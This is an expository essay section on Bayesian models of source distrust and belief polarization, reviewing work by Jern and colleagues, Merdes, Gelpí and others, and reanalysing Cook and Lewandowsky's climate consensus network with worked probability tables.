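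Merdes and colleagues doubt that real people could avoid the shortcut, since they would have to remember every report and recalculate from the beginning each time. So some people may reverse a report simply because they have forgotten where their distrust came from.

Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, found that groups in Laputa polarize under a broad range of conditions. According to Olsson, they do so even with trust updating switched off, so the shortcut cannot be the whole explanation. Pallavicini and her coauthors suggest that the simulated people lack rational people's ability to treat disagreement as a sign that their own judgment may be faulty. Olsson replies that groups also polarize when nobody in them investigates anything, in which case they have no investigations of their own to trust less. He attributes the polarization to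 the fact that people in the model can regard a source as systematically wrong. That seems right, but the person running the simulation chooses the starting levels of trust, so the results show the effects of regarding a source as anti-reliable without establishing when doing so is justified.

### Learning that a source is anti-reliable

Merdes and colleagues tested whether simulated listeners could discover for themselves that a source was anti-reliable. Each listener heard ten reports about H from one source and updated with the shortcut after each. The sources' true reliability ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Some listeners used Olsson's model, some used Bovens and Hartmann's, and some kept their trust fixed at about two-thirds.

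When listeners began with H at 0.5, all three methods were about equally accurate, and all failed with anti-reliable sources. Bovens and Hartmann's model cannot represent such a source, so it was bound to fail. Olsson's model can, but his listeners could not come to recognize one if they started out trusting it. Suppose H is true and an inverter repeatedly denies it. A listener with mean trust of 2/3 moves toward "not H", so she expects the next denial, and her trust rises when it comes. Even if she calculated exactly, she would give "not H" a probability of 11/12 after ten denials.

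Starting with less trust does not solve the problem either. In Olsson's model, a listener whose mean trust is one half learns nothing from the first report, and one who starts below one half will misread honest sources.

Olsson's listeners did better when the experimenters told them how often hypotheses like H were true. They then beat the other two groups on anti-reliable sources, though they still made large errors over much of the range. When H was almost always true or almost always false, they relied so heavily on that knowledge that they practically ignored the reports.

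Merdes and colleagues contrast judging a source by whether its claims fit what one already believes with checking its past claims against known outcomes. Checking outcomes works for pregnancy tests because everyone eventually finds out who was pregnant. A reader who concludes that a lab is anti-reliable because he repeatedly finds its claims implausible has used the weaker method, so his conclusion largely reflects his prior.

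### Which failings produce an inverter

Separating competence from honesty shows how a source can come to be wrong more often than chance. Suppose a source believes the truth about H with probability *c*, and says what it believes with probability *s*. Otherwise it says the opposite. Suppose also that neither probability depends on whether H is true. Then

$$P(\text{yes} \mid H) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{not } H) = (2c-1)(2s-1)$$

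The difference is negative when exactly one of *c* and *s* is below one half.

| Source | Believes the truth (*c*) | Says what it believes (*s*) | Likelihood ratio of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest expert | 0.90 | 1.00 | 9.0 |
| Honest near-guesser | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| Liar who is an expert | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Liar who is a near-guesser | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Liar with the facts backwards | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.6 |

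Ignorance and noise bring *c* down toward one half but not below it, because someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question still guesses right half the time. Incompetence alone therefore rarely justifies a reversal. For *c* to fall below one half, the source must make a systematic error. For example, a birdwatcher who has learned the names of two species the wrong way round will misname them consistently only if she is good at telling them apart.

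When a reader doubts a source's honesty, doubts about its competence therefore weaken the case for reversing its report. A reader who thinks a lab is lying about how close AGI is has reason to reverse its claim only to the extent that he thinks the lab knows the truth. If he also thinks the lab has no idea, he should almost ignore the claim.

Most self-interested lying does not produce an inverter either. A source willing to lie to promote H says yes whether H is true or false, so it is a yes-man. Haenni and Hartmann describe an "occasional liar" as a source that knows the truth and sometimes reports the opposite, and give the example of a defendant who denies being guilty. But this denial, like Lord Astor's, carries no information if innocent defendants make it as often as guilty ones.

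Selective publication has a similar effect. Suppose a drug company runs up to five trials and publishes the first favorable one. Each trial is favorable with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.3 if it doesn't. The probability of a favorable publication is 0.9997 if the drug works and 0.83 if it doesn't, a ratio of 1.20. For a single trial that the company had to publish whatever the result, the ratio would be 2.67. With more trials the ratio gets closer to 1, but it never falls below 1, because each trial is more likely to succeed if the drug works.

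Not knowing how a source fails is also different from thinking it inverts the truth. Haenni and Hartmann model a sensor that reports correctly when it works but can fail in unknown ways. They use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a person leave some probability uncommitted between H and its negation. If the sensor works with probability 0.2, their formula gives a positive reading the same effect as a likelihood ratio of 1.25. Like Bovens and Hartmann's model, their method never treats unknown failures as inversions of the truth.

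But a source can be anti-reliable without lying in both directions. Haenni and Hartmann describe one type of source that always says yes if H is false, but only sometimes if H is true. For example, a poker player might bet heavily on every weak hand and on half of her strong ones. Her heavy bet then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 for a strong hand. She is anti-reliable because she sometimes has a reason to hide a strong hand. Similarly, a boast counts as evidence against success only if the speaker has a comparable reason to keep quiet about real success.

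## Which belief networks let two people move in opposite directions

If one listener thinks a source is more reliable than chance and another thinks it is less reliable than chance, a single report will move them in opposite directions. Many other disagreements can have the same effect, and Jern and colleagues worked out which ones in papers published in 2009 and 2014. They considered two people who accept the same Bayesian network, with the same variables, arrows and conditional probability tables, but have different priors for the root nodes. They then asked when one piece of evidence can push the two people's beliefs apart.

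### A path that bypasses the hypothesis

If the network contains only the hypothesis H and the evidence E, the two people always move in the same direction. Jern and colleagues therefore added a third variable, V, and examined all seven networks that connect the three variables and have no arrow leaving E. The table lists these below the two-variable network, with an invented medical example for each in which H is a disease and E is a test result.

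| Arrows | What V might be | Root nodes | Can two people move in opposite directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H → E | (no V) | H | No |
| H → E, H → V | Another symptom of the disease | H | No |
| V → H → E | A gene that raises the risk of the disease | V | No |
| H → V → E | Antibodies, which the test detects | H | No |
| H → V → E, H → E | Antibodies, if the disease also affects the test directly | H | No |
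| H → E ← V | Blood sugar, which also affects the test | H and V | Yes |
| H ← V → E | The exact disease, if H is only its general class | V | Yes, if V has more than two values |
| V → H → E, V → E | A gene that raises the risk and also affects the test | V | Yes |

Contrary updating requires a path of arrows from a root node to E that bypasses H. The last three rows each have at least one such path, and the first five have none.

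The proof adds a switch to the network, a variable that records whose priors are in use and has an arrow to every root node. If every path from the switch to E passes through H, then once we fix H, the switch makes no difference to E. Both people therefore have the same P(E | H) and the same P(E | not H), so they have the same likelihood ratio and move in the same direction.

For example, two doctors may disagree about whether a patient carries a gene that raises the risk of a disease. They start with different probabilities for the disease but agree on how often sick and healthy patients test positive. If they disagree about the patient's blood sugar, and blood sugar affects the test, they expect different results even assuming he has the disease.

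A path that bypasses H makes contrary updating possible but does not guarantee it. In the network H ← V → E, the evidence bears on H only through V. If V has two values, then V and E form a two-variable network, so the evidence moves both people's beliefs about V in the same direction. Both people also agree on what V implies about H, so their beliefs about H move in the same direction too, as Jern and colleagues prove in a supplement to the 2009 paper.

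Bovens and Hartmann's model of reliability has the same arrows as the blood sugar network, with the source's reliability in place of V, but a single report cannot polarize two listeners about H.

The rule also covers networks with more than three variables. Jern and colleagues conjecture that every network the rule allows can produce contrary updating with suitable probability tables, unless the evidence gives neither person any information about H.

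### Two doctors and one test result

In an example from the 2014 paper, two doctors see the same test result and each becomes more confident in a different diagnosis. Henderson and Gebharter give a version with numbers, in which the probability of a positive result depends on both the disease and the patient's blood sugar:

| | High blood sugar | Low blood sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has the disease | 0.9 | 0.1 |
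| Patient does not have the disease | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Alice gives the disease a probability of 0.8 and high blood sugar a probability of 0.8. Bob gives each of them 0.2. The test comes back positive.

For Alice, a positive result has probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the patient has the disease, and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40 if he does not. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 1.85, and her belief in the disease rises from 0.8 to 0.88. For Bob, the same calculation gives 0.26 and 0.70, so his likelihood ratio is 0.37 and his belief falls from 0.2 to about 0.08.

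With this table, any doctor who puts the probability of high blood sugar above about 54% should raise her belief in the disease after a positive result. As with the two jurors, if Alice and Bob had swapped only their priors for H, they would have moved toward each other, from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.32 and 0.60.

If the test had come back negative, they would have moved toward each other, with Alice falling to 0.63 and Bob rising to 0.38. Jern and colleagues show that swapping the labels of the two results turns any case of divergence into convergence, so a network that allows one also allows the other.

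Both doctors would interpret the positive result the same way if they knew the patient's blood sugar. The result triples the odds of the disease if blood sugar is high and divides them by eight if it is low.

When a patient has low blood sugar, the test behaves like an anti-reliable source, because a positive result is eight times as likely without the disease as with it. When V is independent of H, as it is here, the condition for source types also applies to the values of V. A single piece of evidence can lower belief in H only if, for at least one value of V, the evidence is more probable when H is false than when H is true.

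An example from the 2009 paper is closer to a boast. Carol wants a promotion, and her résumé mentions that she appears in *The Directory of Notable People*. If the directory is reputable, the probability that a person appears in it and mentions it is 0.9 for someone qualified and 0.1 for someone unqualified. If it is disreputable, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, because only someone with little else to offer would pad a résumé with it. A manager who thinks the directory is 90% likely to be reputable has a likelihood ratio of about 5.9 in Carol's favor. For a manager who thinks it is only 10% likely, the ratio is about 0.39, so the entry harms her case, even if neither manager thinks she is lying. The entry makes no difference to a manager who puts the probability at one in three.

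### Mixed evidence

Unequal trust in the two studies probably does not explain why supporters and opponents of the death penalty moved apart in the experiment by Lord and colleagues. Jern and colleagues propose another explanation.

Suppose people believe that researchers tend to find what they expect. If the expert consensus about deterrence is correct, a study supports it with probability 0.9. If the consensus is wrong, the researchers' bias offsets the evidence, and a study is equally likely to support or contradict the consensus. The probability of one study on each side, in a given order, is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the consensus is right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it is wrong, so conflicting studies are evidence against the consensus.

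Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. After reading the two studies, she becomes 88% sure that it does. Bob has the opposite opinions on both points, and his belief in deterrence falls from 20% to 12%. Either study alone would have moved them both in the same direction.

Participants' beliefs mostly followed this pattern as they read, with one exception. Supporters who read the favorable study first became slightly more convinced after reading the unfavorable one, whereas the model predicts they would become less convinced. Lord and colleagues did not report how much individual answers varied, so this may be noise.

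Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment cannot rule out that participants reasoned this way. Henderson and Gebharter reply that the explanation works only if participants held a particular extra belief about experts, which nobody measured.

### Worldviews that predict different evidence

A 1975 study by Daniel Batson is harder to explain because everyone read just one piece of evidence. People with strong and weak Christian beliefs read a story in which church leaders conspired to hide new evidence against the divinity of Jesus. The less religious readers became less certain of their beliefs, while the more religious readers became more certain. Batson suggested that the more religious readers had overcompensated in defending themselves against a threat.

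Jern and colleagues offer an alternative using the network in which V affects both H and E. H is the claim that Jesus is the son of God, V is a worldview, and E is the observation that Christians often face challenges to their faith. On the Christian worldview, H is probably true and Jesus's followers should expect such challenges. On the secular worldview, H is probably false, but if it were true, his followers would probably be protected from them.

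| | Christian worldview | Secular worldview |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that H is true | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of frequent challenges if H is true | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Probability of frequent challenges if H is false | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Alice gives the Christian worldview a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1, so they start with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18 for H. When they observe a challenge, Alice's likelihood ratio is 1.48 and her belief in H rises to 0.87. Bob's ratio is 0.76 and his belief falls to 0.14. Their disagreement about V also explains why they initially disagreed about H, which was not the case for the doctors.

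The numbers work, but the explanation depends on describing the evidence very generally. Batson's participants read about specific evidence and a conspiracy to hide it, not just about Christians facing challenges. Even if a believer expects true religion to attract opponents, it is hard to see why church leaders would be more likely to have such evidence to hide if Jesus was divine than if he wasn't.

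The same network fits a 1991 study by Scott Plous better. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that operators had safely contained, and each side became more confident of its own view. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters expected even a safe plant to have faults and contain them, whereas opponents took any fault as a sign that a plant was unsafe. Both expectations concern the event that participants actually read about.

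Testimony can also move two people in opposite directions. In another example from the 2009 paper, a suspect gives the police an alibi. Someone new to the case may take it as strong evidence of innocence, while a detective who knows the case well may notice a detail in it that only the culprit could know and take it as strong evidence of guilt.

### When the type of source depends on the truth

Even if no type of source is anti-reliable, a report can also lower belief in H when the source's type is correlated with H. The earlier example of a benchmark record that looked like hype worked this way.

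Suppose a source is either a promoter or an honest reporter. Promoters make the report with probability 0.9 whether H is true or false, so a report from a known promoter is no evidence about H. Honest reporters make it with probability 0.5 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false, so their reports favor H with a likelihood ratio of 5. But the listener also thinks promoters are much more common when H is false.

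| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the source is a promoter | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability that a promoter makes the report | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability that an honest reporter makes the report | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Overall probability of the report | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.62/0.82, or about 0.76, so a listener with a prior of 0.2 should lower her belief in H to 0.16. In 1,000 such cases, H is true in 200, and she hears 54 reports from promoters and 70 from honest reporters. H is false in the other 800, and she hears 648 reports from promoters and 8 from honest reporters. H is therefore true in 124 of the 780 cases where she hears a report, or about 16%.

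Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. Within each type, the report either supports H or has no bearing on it, but across both types together it counts against H. The condition given earlier for a mixture of source types assumed that type was independent of H. To drop that assumption, let *wᵢ* be the probability of type *i* if H is true and *uᵢ* its probability if H is false. As before, *tᵢ* and *fᵢ* are the type's chances of making the report when H is true and when it is false. Then

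$$P(\text{report} \mid H) - P(\text{report} \mid \text{not } H) = \sum_i w_i\,(t_i - f_i) + \sum_i (w_i - u_i)\,f_i$$

The first sum measures how well each type tracks the truth. It is 0.28 here, and all of it comes from the honest reporters. The second sum measures how the mixture of types changes with H. It is −0.48 because promoters are more common when H is false and they make the report so often. The total is −0.20, so the report lowers belief in H.

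Such a reversal requires the listener to think that promoters make the report more often than honest reporters do *even when H is true*. Bovens and Hartmann's model rules this out for direct reports of H, because its reliable sources always report H when it is true. Honest reporters must sometimes withhold the report, or the report must concern something that often doesn't happen even when H is true, such as a benchmark record.

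The correlation also has to be strong. With these reporting rates, if promoters are 30% of sources when H is true, they must be more than 65% when H is false. Even if no sources were promoters when H is true, more than half would have to be promoters when H is false.

Finally, a reversal of this kind is justified only if the listener is unsure what type of source she is hearing. In the example, she starts out 78% sure that the source is a promoter, and the report makes her 90% sure. Her belief in H falls because H is less likely if the source is a promoter. If she had known from the start that the source was a promoter, her belief in H would already have been 0.08, and the report would not have changed it. If she had known that it was an honest reporter, the report would have raised her belief from 0.64 to 0.90.

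Whether two listeners would move in opposite directions depends on what they agree about. Suppose they agree on how common promoters are when H is true and when it is false, as they might if the truth of H attracts or repels promoters. The arrow then runs from H to the source type, H is the only root node, and both listeners must move the same way. An optimist with a prior of 0.8 would lower her belief to 0.75, and the skeptic from the example would lower his from 0.2 to 0.16.

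Now suppose the arrow runs from source type to H, perhaps because a field full of promoters makes less progress. The listeners agree on how probable H is given each source type, but can disagree about how common promoters are. The skeptic, who thinks 78% of sources are promoters, still lowers their belief in H from 0.20 to 0.16. A listener who thinks only 20% are promoters raises theirs from 0.52 to 0.58. With these tables, anyone who thinks between about 30% and 100% of sources are promoters lowers their belief on hearing the report.

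*Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case of such a correlation. A study that supports vaccination fits the view that vaccines are safe and scientists are honest. It also fits the view that vaccines are unsafe and scientists manipulate their data to promote them. But fitting the second view doesn't by itself make the study evidence for it. If honest scientists would find a safe vaccine safe in 90% of studies, and manipulators would always publish a favorable result, the likelihood ratio of the first view to the second is 0.9, so someone who considers only these two views should barely change his mind.

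*The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) describes politicians who praise their own party's policies whether or not the policies work. In this model, a source's bias is uncorrelated with whether its claim is true, so listeners only discount what a biased source claims.

### How often networks produce divergence

To test whether their examples were rare exceptions that depended on carefully chosen numbers, Jern and colleagues assigned random conditional probabilities to the three networks that allow contrary updating. In each trial, two simulated people shared these probabilities, received different random priors for the root nodes, and observed the same evidence. They ran 20,000 trials for each network with probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and another 20,000 with probabilities mostly close to 0 or 1. The table shows how often the two people moved further apart.

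| Network | Probabilities mostly near 0 or 1 | Probabilities spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| H → E ← V | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| H ← V → E, where V has four values | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| V → H → E, V → E | 6.4% | 8.0% |

Divergence therefore doesn't require an unusual combination of probabilities. However, the simulations counted any case in which both people's beliefs changed by more than 0.00001, so some of these divergences would be too small to notice. People also don't form their beliefs at random. Anyone drawing up a table for a medical test, for example, would consider whether sick patients usually test positive. Jern and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how common divergence is in real life would require a large collection of networks for everyday problems.

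### Do people follow the networks?

In older studies like Batson's, nobody knows what participants assumed, so Jern and colleagues ran an experiment that supplied the assumptions. They recruited 417 people online and asked them to judge whether a patient's disease was "allozedic" or "hypozedic". The patient had one of four diseases, two in each class. Participants saw a chart of how common each disease was among earlier patients, then two contradictory test results.

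In this network, V is the exact disease and H is its class, either allozedic or hypozedic. V affects both H and the test results. Suppose a doctor gives the two allozedic diseases probabilities of 0.05 and 0.30, and the two hypozedic diseases 0.25 and 0.40. A test names the right disease with probability 0.7 and each wrong one with probability 0.1. If one test names the rarest disease and another names the most common, the first result is probably an error, and the doctor's belief that the disease is hypozedic should rise from 0.65 to 0.82. The same results should make a doctor with the opposite priors more confident that it is allozedic. If the tests instead name the other two diseases, both doctors should give each class a probability of 0.5.

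Participants saw test results that should have made them more certain of their initial judgment in the polarization condition and less certain in the moderation condition. In the control condition, the tests named only the classes, which should have left certainty unchanged. About a third of participants also had to say which test was more likely to be right before giving their final judgment. Jern and colleagues discarded 12 responses from people who seemed to have misread the chart.

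People tended to shift in the predicted directions, but many did not. Among those who had to choose between the tests, 43% became more certain in the polarization condition, compared with 22% in the control condition. In the moderation condition, 63% became less certain, compared with 39% of controls. Among those who did not have to choose, people in the polarization condition were again more likely than controls to become more certain, but the most common response, at 40%, was to become *less* certain. Jern and colleagues describe the results as "qualified support" for their account.

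Gelpí and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 American adults, who all had to choose between the tests. In the polarization condition, 44.8% became more certain, compared with 30.5% of controls, but the average change in certainty was almost the same in the two groups. People moderated their beliefs much more readily. A model limited to two possibilities at a time matched their answers better than exact Bayesian calculation did.

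A second study by Gelpí and colleagues, with 1,206 adults, tested whether self-interest would increase polarization. It used stories about problems in participants' home states, such as a polluted lake or a crop pest. For half the participants, fixing one of the possible causes would raise their taxes. The results resembled those of the first study, and the possible tax increase made no significant difference to how people responded to the tests. In both studies, people polarized less than they should have.

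These experiments examined how people handle conflicting test results, not how they respond to a speaker they distrust. The tests had no motives, and participants had no reason to think one test was worse than the other. A participant who became more certain had dismissed one result as a probable error and believed the other, rather than treating a result as evidence for its opposite.

Young, Madsen and de-Wit (2024), in *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence*, came closer to testing distrust. They told 351 British participants about a politician accused of a scandal. Three commentators thought the politician was guilty and three innocent. In one version, the three who said "guilty" had similar backgrounds, political views and sources of information, while the three who said "innocent" differed from one another. Another version reversed this.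 People who rely on the same information can all make the same mistake, so their agreement should count for less.

Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. On average, they finished 8.0 points lower when the accusers were the similar group and 2.9 points higher when the defenders were. The same six opinions moved people in opposite directions, depending on which group they had reason to doubt. But even the similar group shifted opinion toward its own view, by an average of 3.9 points, compared with 9.3 for the varied group. On average, participants gave less weight to the group they had reason to doubt, but did not treat its opinions as evidence for the opposite view.

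## The climate consensus model of Cook and Lewandowsky

Jern and colleagues made up the probabilities in most of their examples. In *Rational Irrationality* (2016), John Cook and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky told people that climate scientists agree about human-caused global warming, then estimated a network's probabilities by finding the values that best reproduced people's responses. The paper is also a chapter of Cook's dissertation, *Closing the “consensus gap” by communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2016).

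Cook and Lewandowsky found that the consensus message seemed to make a small group of Americans less convinced of human-caused warming, and they attributed this to distrust of climate scientists. But the kind of distrust they describe would not have been enough to lower anyone's belief.

### The experiment

Cook and Lewandowsky surveyed 325 Americans and 400 Australians online in early 2013, with samples chosen to resemble each country's population. Some participants, picked at random, read a short text with a graphic explaining that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Some people in both groups also saw a quotation from a well-qualified climate scientist, but its effect was small and did not depend on the other factors, so the main analysis omits it.

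Everyone then answered questions about their support for free markets, which was used to measure political worldview. They also rated climate scientists' trustworthiness and expertise, estimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming, and said whether they accepted this themselves. Finally, they estimated how much of the long-term change in temperature, sea level and extreme weather humans had caused, which was the study's measure of attribution.

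The message clearly raised estimates of agreement among scientists, which averaged 91% with it and 57% without it. Acceptance of human-caused warming also rose slightly overall. The message had the most effect on strong supporters of free markets in Australia but the least effect on them in the United States. Among the very strongest American supporters, acceptance seemed to be lower for those who had read the message.

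The statistical evidence for this difference between the countries is weak. The relevant test is for a three-way interaction, meaning that free-market support changes the message's effect differently in the two countries. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference, was .060 for acceptance and .042 for attribution. Both are close to the usual cutoff of .05, but only the attribution result meets it. After setting aside what the other factors explained, the interaction accounted for about half a percent of the variation in each set of answers, while free-market support alone accounted for 26% in acceptance and 14% in attribution. Cook and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the effects are small, but point out that the message was very short.

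A strong interaction would still not prove that anyone's acceptance fell. The paper's graphs show straight lines fitted to the answers of people who did and didn't read the message. Two lines with different slopes must cross somewhere, and past that point the message appears to backfire. The fitted lines could look much the same if the message had no effect on the strongest free-market supporters. Cook and Lewandowsky say that separate analyses of each country, in an online supplement, confirm their description of the results.

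They also report that the message made free-market Americans more distrustful of climate scientists. The three-way interaction for trust was far from significant (p = .344), although the message's average effect on trust differed between the countries (p = .027). The clearest three-way interaction was for expertise (p = .010). The message slightly lowered Americans' ratings of climate scientists' expertise, except among those least supportive of free markets. So Americans may have come to doubt the scientists' competence as well as their honesty, which would weaken the case for inferring the opposite of what the scientists say.

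### Did the skeptics believe the message?

The abstract of *Rational Irrationality* says that strong free-market supporters in the United States lowered their estimate of how many scientists agree. But the results section says that Americans' estimates rose by a similar amount whatever their worldview, and the conclusion also reports a rise across the political spectrum. The results section is more plausible because people who read the message had to pass a check that they remembered its figure.

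In one version, people read that 97% of scientists agree and concluded that fewer agree than they had thought, the opposite of what the message claimed. In the other, they accepted the 97% figure but took it as evidence against warming. The second reaction is closer to that of a reader who accepts a lab's benchmark score and then expects AGI later than before.

### The network and its eight numbers

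The network has four variables, each with two values:

- **Worldview (W):** whether the person supports free markets.
- **Trust (T):** whether climate scientists are trustworthy.
- **Hypothesis (H):** whether humans are causing global warming.
- **Evidence (E):** whether there is a scientific consensus that they are.

Arrows run from worldview (W) to both the hypothesis (H) and trust (T), and from both H and T to the evidence (E). Worldview is the only root node, and its path to the evidence through trust bypasses H, so two people with the same conditional probability tables but different worldviews can update their beliefs in opposite directions. Jern and colleagues explain Batson's study of Christian believers in a similar way, but without trust as a separate variable.

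The tables contain eight probabilities. Two give the chance that warming is real for a person with each worldview, two do the same for trust, and the other four give the chance of a consensus for each combination of T and H. To estimate them, Cook and Lewandowsky converted every answer to a number between 0 and 1 and treated it as a probability. They used answers from people who had not seen the message as beliefs before the evidence, and answers from those who had seen it as beliefs afterwards, with the probability of a consensus set to 1. They then ran a computer search, separately for each country, for the eight values that brought the network's predictions closest to the answers, using 1,177 data points from the United States and 1,400 from Australia.

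| Fitted probability | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Warming is real, given no free-market support | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Warming is real, given full free-market support | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Scientists are trustworthy, given no free-market support | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Scientists are trustworthy, given full free-market support | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Consensus, if warming is real and scientists are trustworthy | 0.77 | 0.98 |
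| Consensus, if warming is not real and scientists are trustworthy | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Consensus, if warming is real and scientists are untrustworthy | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Consensus, if warming is not real and scientists are untrustworthy | 0.84 | 0.48 |

(The published figure labels the last four values by trust first and warming second. Reading the labels in the opposite order would contradict the paper's account of the Australian results, and would barely change the American calculations below.)

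Cook and Lewandowsky focus on the last row. They interpret the American figure of 0.84 as an expectation that untrustworthy scientists would produce a consensus even if warming were not real, perhaps by colluding or through "groupthink". They see the Australian figure of 0.48 as a sign that Australians are less suspicious. They attribute the reversed updates of some American conservatives to this expectation of a fabricated consensus.

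### Expecting a fabricated consensus is not enough

The published values are enough to work out what happens to an American at the extreme free-market end of the scale. The calculations from here on use those values but are not in the paper. This person starts with a belief of 0.18 that humans are causing warming and 0.28 that climate scientists are trustworthy, both expressed as probabilities. The table shows 10,000 such cases.

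| | Cases | Cases with a consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Warming real, scientists trustworthy | 488 | 374 |
| Warming real, scientists untrustworthy | 1,285 | 55 |
| Warming not real, scientists trustworthy | 2,266 | 25 |
| Warming not real, scientists untrustworthy | 5,961 | 4,998 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,452 |

Warming is real in 429 of the 5,452 cases with a consensus, so learning of the consensus lowers her belief in warming from 0.18 to about 0.08, with a likelihood ratio of 0.40. Her trust in the scientists also falls, from 0.28 to 0.07.

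In the second row, untrustworthy scientists almost never agree that warming is real when it is. They are about 19 times as likely to reach a consensus on warming when it is *not* happening, which makes them close to inverters. This is strange because people who suspect a hoax usually think that scientists promote warming for money, status or political reasons, and scientists with those motives would have no reason to stop if warming were real.

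Suppose that untrustworthy scientists would proclaim a consensus whatever the facts. This changes one number, the probability of a consensus if warming is real and scientists are untrustworthy, from 0.04 to 0.84. The second row of the table then has 1,077 cases with a consensus instead of 55. Warming is now real in 1,451 of the 6,474 cases with a consensus, so her belief rises from 0.18 to 0.22. Her trust still falls, to 0.06.

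With this change, untrustworthy scientists become randomizers like those in Bovens and Hartmann's model, with *a* equal to 0.84. Because she still gives some chance that the scientists are trustworthy, the consensus raises her belief in warming. It does the same at every other level of free-market support.

With the other seven values unchanged, her belief falls whenever the altered number is below about 0.55. For her belief to fall, then, she must think that untrustworthy scientists are at least one and a half times as likely to proclaim a consensus if warming is not real as if it is, but she doesn't have to think that they almost always proclaim the opposite of the truth.

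Replacing American values with Australian ones shows which number matters more. Each row below starts from the American table and changes only the values that describe how untrustworthy scientists behave.

| Values used | Consensus if warming is real | Consensus if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief in warming, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both American | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Australian value if warming is not real | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
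| Australian value if warming is real | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.46 | 0.24 |
| Both Australian | 0.94 | 0.48 | 2.53 | 0.35 |

If Australia's 0.48 replaces the 0.84 that Cook and Lewandowsky emphasize, her belief still falls, but by less. If Australia's 0.94 replaces the 0.04 instead, her belief rises, even though she still strongly expects untrustworthy scientists to fabricate a consensus. In the Australian table, untrustworthy scientists are about twice as likely to agree on warming if it is real as if it is not, so even their agreement is some evidence for it.

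Whether the update reverses also depends on initial trust. If an Australian at the extreme free-market end shared the American's views of how untrustworthy scientists behave, the consensus would still raise her belief very slightly, because she starts with a 0.48 probability that scientists are trustworthy. The consensus would no longer lower the American's belief if her own trust were above about 0.51.

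### Why the other number matters

Cook and Lewandowsky considered the probability of a consensus if warming is real and scientists are untrustworthy. Before fitting the network, they said they did not expect this probability to be a significant factor, because people who accept warming tend to trust climate scientists, which makes the combination improbable.

The population as a whole considers it improbable that scientists would be untrustworthy even if warming were real, but an American at the extreme free-market end gives this a probability of 0.72. Her estimate of how likely a consensus would be in a warming world therefore depends mostly on what she thinks untrustworthy scientists would do.

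The same problem appears in the illustrative numbers that Cook and Lewandowsky chose before looking at their data. They assume that untrustworthy scientists reach a consensus with probability 0.1 if warming is real and 0.5 if it is not, and a strong free-market supporter's belief in warming falls from 0.10 to 0.04. If both probabilities are 0.5, her belief rises to 0.12.

Cook and Lewandowsky compare their explanation to Jern and colleagues' account of the Christian believers, who expected challenges to their faith. But belief rose in that example because, under the Christian worldview, challenges were more likely if Jesus was the son of God than if he was not. Expecting challenges did not itself strengthen belief.

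Henderson and Gebharter describe the climate model as explaining polarization by combining source reliability with worldview. Worldview explains why people start with different levels of trust and different beliefs about warming, but it does not make belief fall in the fitted American network. Belief falls because the model treats untrustworthy scientists as anti-reliable, and the fall disappears when they are treated as randomizers instead.

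Numbers like 0.04 and 0.84 are hard to explain as the product of a reasonable suspicion. They require genuine warming to produce agreement among honest scientists and disagreement among dishonest ones. The belief that scientists naturally argue about real discoveries, so that near-unanimity suggests pressure to conform, does not fit the rest of the fitted table, in which trustworthy scientists agree 77% of the time if warming is real and almost never if it is not.

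### How much the fit can tell us

The fall from 0.18 to 0.08 applies to a person at the very end of the free-market scale. The network predicts much smaller changes for most Americans.

| Free-market support (0 to 1) | Belief in warming before | Belief in warming after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Belief falls only when free-market support is above about 0.69, and the largest falls are at the levels of support that probably the fewest people hold. Cook and Lewandowsky shaded the part of each graph that covers 95% of participants and warned that the curves outside it are extrapolations. The Australian sample had fewer strong free-market supporters, so its curve extends even further beyond the data.

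Treating answers on a rating scale as probabilities also creates a problem. The network treats a lukewarm supporter of free markets as someone equally likely to be a full supporter or an opponent. When she learns of the consensus, the network also lowers the probability that she is a full supporter, from 0.50 to 0.42. A short text about climate scientists is unlikely to change anyone's view of economic policy that much.

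The Australian network also seems to exaggerate the effect of the message. For someone in the middle of the free-market scale, it predicts that belief in warming will rise from 0.52 to 0.81. Such a large rise is hard to reconcile with the experiment, where the message accounted for only about 1% of the variation in acceptance across the two countries. Cook and Lewandowsky say they are interested in the general pattern of belief change, not in how accurately the network reproduces the answers, so it is risky to read much into individual fitted values.

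A more basic limitation is that nobody answered the questions both before and after reading the message. The study compared different people with similar worldviews, so it could not show any individual reversing.

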